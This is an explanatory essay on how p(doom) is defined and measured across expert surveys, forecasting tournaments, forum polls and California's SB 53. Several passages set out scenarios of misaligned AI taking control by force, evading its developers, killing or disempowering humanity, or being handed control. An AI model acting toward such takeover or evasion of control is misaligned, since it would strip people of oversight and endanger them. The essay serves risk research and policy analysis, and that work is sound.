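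Someone who gives extreme outcomes a high probability isn't necessarily a pessimist overall. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

### Rob Bensinger's questions about lost value

In 2021, Rob Bensinger sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues, and 44 answered, according to *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*. He asked, without mentioning death or control, how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The two possible causes he gave were that humanity hadn't done enough technical research on AI safety and that AI systems hadn't done what the people deploying them wanted.

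Both causes are, at least in principle, matters of fact, but the outcome is almost entirely a matter of judgement. Respondents had to decide what makes a future valuable, which futures were attainable and how large a loss is "drastic". Someone who expected people to live comfortably in the Solar System while AI wasted the other galaxies could have given a very high probability. Someone who expected a violent takeover could have given a low probability if they thought an AI-run future would be worth about as much as a human-run one.

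The clause about AI not doing what its deployers wanted also excludes some terrible futures. If a dictator used obedient AI to make his rule permanent, that future wouldn't count, however much value it destroyed, because the AI would have done what he wanted.

Bensinger's respondents gave notably higher figures than respondents to three earlier anonymous surveys with somewhat similar questions, according to a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*. In another survey, which asked about "existential catastrophe" from AI, the mean was 23% and the median 10%. Its organisers had expected higher answers than Bensinger's because they hadn't restricted the cause to a lack of safety research or to disobedient AI. They suggested that some respondents had read "existential catastrophe" as extinction despite the explanations provided, and that a future "drastically less" valuable than it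 could have been sounds more likely than an existential catastrophe.

Another commenter thought high answers made sense if small flaws in how humanity sets up its future can have huge effects, since people are unlikely to set things up perfectly. This is again the worry about fragile value. The commenter suspected that this was an underrated source of disagreement among researchers, and that the disagreement was partly about values.

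Formal definitions can also cover more than respondents notice. One survey's definition included any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this would technically include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI, built in time, could have prevented.

The table shows which parts of Maya's forecast belong in her answers to three of these questions. It assumes that AI disobeys its makers in classes 1 to 3 and does what people want in classes 4 to 6. "Depends" means that she can't answer without making her own judgment.

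| Outcome class | Maya's forecast | "Extremely bad" for humanity | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Drastically less value because AI disobeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All humans die, nothing of value follows | 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. AI successors replace humanity and flourish | 10% | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| 3. AI takes control by force, humans live on | 10% | Depends | Depends | Depends |
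| 4. Humans hand over control and live well | 25% | Depends | Depends | No |
| 5. Humans keep control, little potential value | 20% | Depends | No | No |
| 6. Humans keep control, the future goes well | 30% | No | No | No |
| **Possible answers** | | **15–70%** | **15–50%** | **5–25%** |

Bensinger's wording gives Maya the smallest range, even though it sounds the most philosophical, because its condition about disobedient AI excludes the two large classes that people disagree about most.

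The choice of respondents can matter as much as the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people attending an event on the subject at Harvard answered an adapted version of the general extinction question. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in an earlier survey. The organisers had added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank space for a number. They also thought that people who choose to attend such an event probably differ from AI researchers in general, and that AI had advanced a great deal in the two years or more between the surveys.

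In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential security gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. That wording omits "similarly severe", so a comfortable but irreversible handover of control clearly counts. This may have raised the figures, but so would the choice of attendees, who included leading figures from organisations that work to prevent such disasters.

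### Asking people what they count as doom

Few surveys directly ask people which outcomes they would call doom, but one informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum did. Its organiser listed possible futures from worst to mildest, and participants marked the mildest one they would still call doom. The list began with a catastrophe of mass suffering, followed by human extinction. Further along, an AI kept about a thousand people alive on a space station forever, or killed a tenth of humanity and took control. Near the mild end, an AI took control without bloodshed and human welfare rose rapidly. In the last items, humans stayed in control but became much less equal.

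About 80% of the 21 respondents, probably 17 people, didn't count disempowerment as doom. Even if the sample had been random, the share in the larger group could plausibly have been anywhere from about 60% to 92%. But the respondents were readers of one or two forums who chose to take part, so the poll can't show what AI researchers or the public think. It is decent evidence that people who use the term p(doom) disagree about what it covers.

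The single scale also forced everyone to rank the futures in the same order, which the organiser acknowledged not everybody would agree with. Ines, the successionist, would count a wasted future under human control as doom, but wouldn't count human extinction as doom if humanity had flourishing successors, so no point on the scale matched her view.

The same poll asked for probabilities. Twelve people answered the question on a catastrophe with mass loss of life, and the median was 15%. The median for disempowerment without mass loss of life was also 15%. Only five to seven people answered each of the last three questions. One participant put mass loss of life at 15% and disempowerment without it at 60%, and pointed out that their p(doom) was therefore 15% or 75%, depending on whether the definition included disempowerment.

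Another commenter objected that the milder disasters on the scale weren't realistic, because people who have become powerless and get in the way of whoever is in charge "just end up dead". That is a forecast, and someone who holds it has little reason to care whether disempowerment counts as doom, since they put nearly all the probability on extinction.

Surveys of the public have mostly asked what people expect. In an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). At least 10% of respondents therefore thought a loss of control likely but not the end of humanity. These answers don't show how bad they thought that would be. They also can't be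 compared directly with the researchers' percentages, because "somewhat likely" has no number attached.

A poll question can also ask only for an overall verdict. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers what long-term effect they expected AI to have on humanity. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 48.5% expected a very good or fairly good effect, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. Nearly two-thirds also found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, so at least one researcher in ten must have expected a good effect while finding that risk plausible. We can't tell from the answers whether these researchers expected people to avoid the danger or thought that a future under AI control might be fine.

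None of these questions measures whether people would think replacement by AI is bad. Samuel's report that most people would probably find succession repugnant is plausible, but it is an impression. Pollsters could test this by describing a world without humans where conscious machines flourish, and asking whether it would be better or worse than a world where humans live on as they do now. A good poll would have separate questions about humans choosing to die out and about machines killing them.

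### A survey in two steps

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) noted that earlier surveys hadn't examined the beliefs behind experts' scepticism. An expert with a low p(doom) might think that AI will stay weak, that people will control it, or that losing control to it wouldn't be so bad. A single probability can't distinguish these views, but a two-step survey could.

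In the first step, respondents would divide 100 points among a complete list of outcomes that don't overlap. Each outcome's description would include only facts, such as how many people are alive, how long they live, who commands the armies, whether people agreed to these conditions and whether they can change them. For futures without humans, the description would also have to state whether the machines have experiences, since that can affect how people judge the outcome.

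In the second step, the same respondents would say whether each outcome counts as doom, including outcomes to which they had given no probability, and rate how good it would be on a scale from an empty universe to the best future they can imagine. Half the respondents could do this step first, in case thinking about how terrible an outcome would be changes how likely it seems. At the end, everyone would also state a p(doom) directly. If Maya's forecast and verdicts implied 50% but she stated 10%, the researchers would know she meant something different by the word, or hadn't thought her answer through.

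The survey has to ask each person both how likely each outcome is and whether it counts as doom. Suppose half of a group counts only extinction as doom, and gives extinction a 5% probability and a handover 60%. The other half counts both outcomes and gives each 5%. The two halves report a p(doom) of 5% and 10%, so the average is 7.5%. If researchers had asked one sample for probabilities and another for verdicts, they would have known only two things about a handover: its average probability was 32.5%, and half of people counted it as doom. Multiplying these and adding the 5% for extinction would give about 21%, nearly three times the true average.

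With both steps, researchers could also work out how much of the gap between a worried group and a sceptical one comes from different forecasts and how much from different verdicts, as with Ana and Ben. If most of the gap came from verdicts, more evidence about what AI can do might barely narrow it.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025, and could revise their answers after seeing their colleagues' reasoning. The severity scale ran from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The researchers had already defined the top of the scale, using measures such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so the experts were estimating how large a harm would be rather than deciding whether it counted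 as a catastrophe. The 24 risks also overlap, so adding up their probabilities would not give a p(doom). For example, a cyberattack could both spread false information and concentrate power.

The forum poll comes closer in design, because it included questions about verdicts, probabilities and an overall p(doom), but it had far too few answers. One commenter complained that it contained 25 question marks and would take many hours to answer properly. A full two-step survey would take even longer. To estimate a share of about 80% to within five percentage points, researchers would need answers from around 250 randomly chosen people, which would mean inviting about 2,500 at the response rate of the latest AI Impacts survey.

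## Defining doom by events that can be counted

A two-step survey would record forecasts and verdicts separately. Some forecasters and legislators have instead tried to leave out the verdict by replacing "doom" with an event that people could confirm by counting.

### The clairvoyance test

A question passes the clairvoyance test if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking anything back. The clairvoyant knows every fact about the future but has no opinions about it and won't guess what a questioner means. She couldn't say whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 without asking what the questioner would call a catastrophe, but she could say whether fewer than 5,000 people will be alive at the end of 2100.

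An event can pass the test even if it is hard to predict or nobody would be around to check whether it happened. But if two people give different probabilities for an event that passes, they disagree about what will happen rather than about what a word means.

### What the 2022 tournament asked

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict high-stakes events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and could win prizes for good arguments.

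In the AI results that Rose Hadshar wrote up with the Institute, an AI catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humans within five years. For extinction, participants estimated the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". The table shows the median answers of the superforecasters and the AI experts.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
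|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Everyone was asked about the same number of survivors, so different ideas of doom can't explain much of that gap. One participant later wrote that arguing about such a well-defined p(doom) was frustrating, but that it showed the main disagreement was about whether AI would transform the world this century. That disagreement can't explain the whole gap, because the experts' median was still six times as high when the organisers asked a smaller group to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100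 rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because the participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and both groups had underestimated AI. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. That is a reason to doubt long-range estimates that relied on slow progress. But across all 38 questions, the more accurate participants didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk, so the results don't show whose figures for 2100 to trust.

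The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for distant dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. The participants who did this best tended to give lower risk estimates. Hadshar cautions that the superforecasters scored well because they were good at predicting each other, and that they are a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts together. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find near-term events that stand in for distant ones.

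A question can also pass the clairvoyance test and still depend on someone's judgement. The tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The clairvoyant could say whether he will, but Bostrom would decide what counts as AGI. Asking whether a panel of philosophers will call the world of 2100 a catastrophe would make "doom" countable in the same way, but the panel would still have to judge what counts as a catastrophe.

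### A collapse that lasts a million years

In 2023 the Institute brought together 11 people very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse is unrecoverable if it starts before 2100 and, for at least a million continuous years, either the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year or the population stays below 1 million.

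At the end, the worried group's median probability of such a catastrophe from AI was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. When the organisers asked instead about more than 60% of humans dying within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. Changing the event raised the sceptics' figure about eightfold, but the two groups were still far apart.

The worried group and the sceptics came much closer on a broader question, with medians of 40% and 30%. The question covered the next thousand years, and also counted a halving of the population through misaligned AI and average human well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The sceptics spread their probability over the whole thousand years, while the worried group put most of theirs before 2100. Because the organisers had changed the deadline as well as the list of outcomes, the results don't show how much of the groups' earlier disagreement was about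 which outcomes to count.

### Fifty people in California

Legislators also need definitions that don't depend on who is reading them. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI policy documents, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two harms. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or there is more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

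- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which can also be counted. The clairvoyant could count the dead and add up the damage, but she would have to ask what "serious", "meaningful", "material" and "foreseeable" mean. Courts regularly decide what such words mean, so a law can work without fully passing her test.

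Legislators chose the number 50. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An incident that killed 60 people would therefore count now but would not have counted under the earlier version, though nothing about AI changed in between. Legislators also decided which losses count. The earlier version covered damage to "rights in money or property", whereas the committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists an exemption for falls in the value of shares among the changes that answered opponents' concerns.

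The law also exempts lawful activity of the federal government, however many people it kills. The exemption may reflect a state's limited power over the federal government more than a view that such deaths matter less. Even so, someone who fears an AI-equipped army more than a runaway model couldn't use the law's definition to measure what worries them.

### Where values come back in

Researchers who study risk have long known that choosing a measure is partly a value judgement, even when everything it measures can be counted. Suppose in one year a mine's 1,000 workers dig a million tonnes of coal, and ten of them die. New machines then let 200 workers dig two million tonnes a year, and four die. The mine is now five times safer per tonne but twice as dangerous per worker. Both calculations are correct, but an energy minister and a miner's family would probably choose different measures.

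The superforecasters' answers in the 2022 tournament contain a similar reversal. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, nearly twice their figure for AI, but a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of their figure for AI. Which danger is greater depends on whether one cares more about a tenth of humanity dying or about extinction, and that can't be determined from the forecasts.

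Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that perhaps nothing in recorded history would qualify as a catastrophe under the tournament's rule, which requires at least 10% of people to die within five years. Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades. If AI-designed diseases killed 2% of people every year for twenty years, about a third of the people alive at the start would die, yet no five-year period would reach 10%. *Extinction of the human species* mentions another proposal, which defines a global catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. With 8.3 billion people alive, the tournament's 10% means 830 million deaths, 83 times the 10 million in that proposal.

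The tournament's threshold for extinction is just as arbitrary. It would count as extinction if an AI kept only 4,000 people alive, contented in a zoo, but not if a pathogen killed 99.99% of people, which would leave more than 800,000 alive, according to Scientific American.

One participant in an AI safety training programme tried to define doom without a threshold, because any threshold can be disputed. The participant defined it as a state in which AI makes dangerous conditions worse faster than before, and faster than people can correct them. But this definition would include a small problem that grows slightly faster than people can fix it, and the first month of an epidemic that doctors later controlled. Someone also has to say what a good condition is before anyone can tell whether conditions are getting worse.

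A population count depends on who counts as human. In the discussion of the 2023 study, Ryan Greenblatt imagined AIs that kill nearly everyone but freeze a few hundred thousand people and later give humanity a modest share of resources. The clairvoyant would have to ask whether the frozen people count as alive, and she would have to ask the same about minds copied onto computers. Greenblatt counts successors as human if humanity chose them, even if they aren't biologically human, so the gradual transformation to which Maya gave a 5% probability might not reduce his count.

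The million-year rule in the 2023 study sets a numerical threshold for "permanent." Under that rule, a collapse that lasted 900,000 years, about 180 times as long as recorded history, wouldn't be an existential catastrophe, though most people who lived during it would presumably consider it one.

Greenblatt thought the 2023 definition covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophe he expected. In the takeovers he considered typical, the economy grows very fast and the AIs keep a reasonable number of humans alive, so neither the economy nor the population falls below the definition's limits. Even a violent takeover that killed billions might not meet the definition.

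In reply to Greenblatt, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* explains that the Institute's staff had wanted a definition closer to Toby Ord's. After interviewing experts, they dropped an "unrecoverable dystopia" and the destruction of humanity's potential because they couldn't find satisfactory criteria for either, not because anybody had argued that these outcomes didn't matter. Their worried advisers thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough.

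The staff asked about loss of control by asking when participants expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force deciding the future. The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. The staff admitted that this wording also covers futures in which people choose to defer to AI advisers, and that it is unclear how it applies if humans merge with AI.

Greenblatt suggested a more factual test, under which humans have lost control when the AIs in charge could easily kill or torture them if they wanted to. A benevolent government of AIs would also meet this test, so he added that either nobody intended these AIs as successors, or the people who appointed them would later think it would have been much better to align them properly or to stay in control. He regretted that the definition had to be so complex. The added condition makes the definition depend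 on a value judgment again, because the clairvoyant would need to know how people would judge the result.

### The quarrel over the term

Some people would rather stop using the term p(doom) than keep trying to fix its definition. A critic on LessWrong calls it "hopelessly vague" and objects that "My p(doom) is 40%" sounds exact, so listeners don't think to ask what it means, whereas "I'm worried about AI" is obviously vague. The critic has met people who think AI might kill 99.999% of humanity but who put their p(doom) at about zero, because they expect the AI to keep some humans alive for science or for trade with aliens.

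The critic also thinks that a p(doom) figure given without explanation hides what people can do about the danger. Some people give a low figure because they are sure humanity will see the risk and slow down. A listener may take that figure as a reason not to slow down, even though it depends on humanity doing so.

Defenders of the term answered in the comments. One wrote that his 50% might not mean the same as somebody else's, but was still alarming and no vaguer than saying he was worried. Another suggested defining the term whenever it comes up. The host of the podcast *Doom Debates* said that more than a third of his guests either get stuck on what a probability is or give a figure such as 0.1%. He found a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and Dean Ball much clearer once Tegmark had said more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%. In his view, their figures explained most of their disagreement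 about policy.

This defence works better for high figures than for low ones. Somebody who says 50% thinks that something terrible is about as likely as not, which is worth asking about even if, as with Maya, half of that probability is for a comfortable handover. A low figure isn't reassuring, because the speaker may expect nearly everybody to die and not count that as doom. A large gap between figures also doesn't have to come from different forecasts, as Maya's four figures showed. So the term is reasonable for starting a conversation about what somebody expects, but it reports the result poorly.

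### Keeping the parts apart

A better report would give the event, the date by which it would happen, its probability, whether the speaker counts it as doom, and the values that judgment depends on. Most of the ambiguities King lists come from leaving out the event or the date.

The table applies this format to a blogger's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everybody. The reviewer didn't use the format, and the row on values is an inference from the rest.

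| | Misaligned AI | Other AI routes | A disappointing future |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Event** | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in another way | Humanity survives, but the future falls short of what it could have been |
| **Date** | Not given | "In the near future" | Not given |
| **Probability** | 2.6% | Below 10%, maybe about 8% | Not given |
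| **Verdict** | Doom | Not part of the reviewer's p(doom) | Not doom, but where most of the lost value lies |
| **Value assumed** | Permanent loss of control belongs with death | Permanent loss of control belongs with extinction | The baseline is a better future, not today's world |

A headline would report a p(doom) of 2.6%. Many people would also count the 8%, and because the "other ways" exclude misaligned AI, the two figures would add up to about 10.6%. The third column may be the most important to the reviewer, but it has no probability.

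The reviewer calculated the 2.6% by multiplying the probabilities of five steps, each assuming the earlier ones have happened (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%). The reviewer estimated a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that current training methods fail to align them, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that no near miss makes people shut the AI down, and an 80% chance that it can kill or otherwise disempower everyone. The figure already allows for people responding to the danger, which answers part of the LessWrong critic's complaint.

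Specifying which event a probability covers is harder than it looks. The reviewer defines the 2.6% as the chance that everybody is killed or disempowered, but elsewhere calls it the chance of extinction. The reviewer also claims that the review's readers are much more likely to die from a misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident. That comparison requires the chance of death alone, which the reviewer never separates from the chance of disempowerment.

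### Which decisions need a verdict

The report should use the event that matters for the decision at hand. Some decisions require only the probability of a countable event, but others depend on outcomes that people judge differently.

| Decision | Probability needed | Disputed judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to stockpile vaccines and food | More than 10% of people die within five years | None |
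| Whether developers must report dangerous incidents | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident | None |
| How to divide money between AI and nuclear risk | Mass death and extinction, for each danger | How much worse extinction is than mass death |
| Whether to delay advanced AI | Extinction, and deaths that AI medicine could prevent | How much future generations count |
| Whether to hand over control for good, or ban superintelligence for good | All six outcome classes | What makes a future worth having |

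If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1%, a $10 billion safeguard that cuts that chance by a tenth saves 830,000 lives on average (0.01 × 0.1 × 830 million), at about $12,000 each. At 25%, the cost per life saved is about $500. Even at 0.01%, the superforecasters' figure for 2030, it is about $1.2 million, which many governments would pay. This calculation doesn't require deciding whether a handover is doom, or, within this range, knowing the probability very accurately. One sceptic in the 2023 study made much the same point, writing that a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy, because both are far too high.

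Dividing a budget between AI and nuclear weapons is harder, because which risk ranks higher depends on the event one chooses. In surveys before and after the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000. But when the superforecasters divided $50 billion after the tournament, imagining a world that spent nothing on these risks, they gave the most to nuclear risk. Hadshar suggests the answers may differ because the superforecasters saw AI as underfunded compared with nuclear risk. Neither a probability nor a verdict would show how much is already spent on each risk.

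Two people can agree on every number and still disagree about whether to delay AI. Suppose that waiting ten years would lower the chance of extinction by half a percentage point. That would save about 42 million of the 8.3 billion people alive now, on average. Suppose also that AI medicine would otherwise prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, so waiting would lead to 60 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Someone who counts only people alive today would reject the delay, but someone who also counts the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in the next billion years would accept it, because it would save 50 trillion lives on average.

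Counting events helps least with decisions that are meant to be permanent. Before a vote on permanently handing control to AI, for example, forecasters could estimate how many people would die and how happy the survivors would say they were. A voter who values self-government for its own sake could believe every estimate and still vote against the handover.
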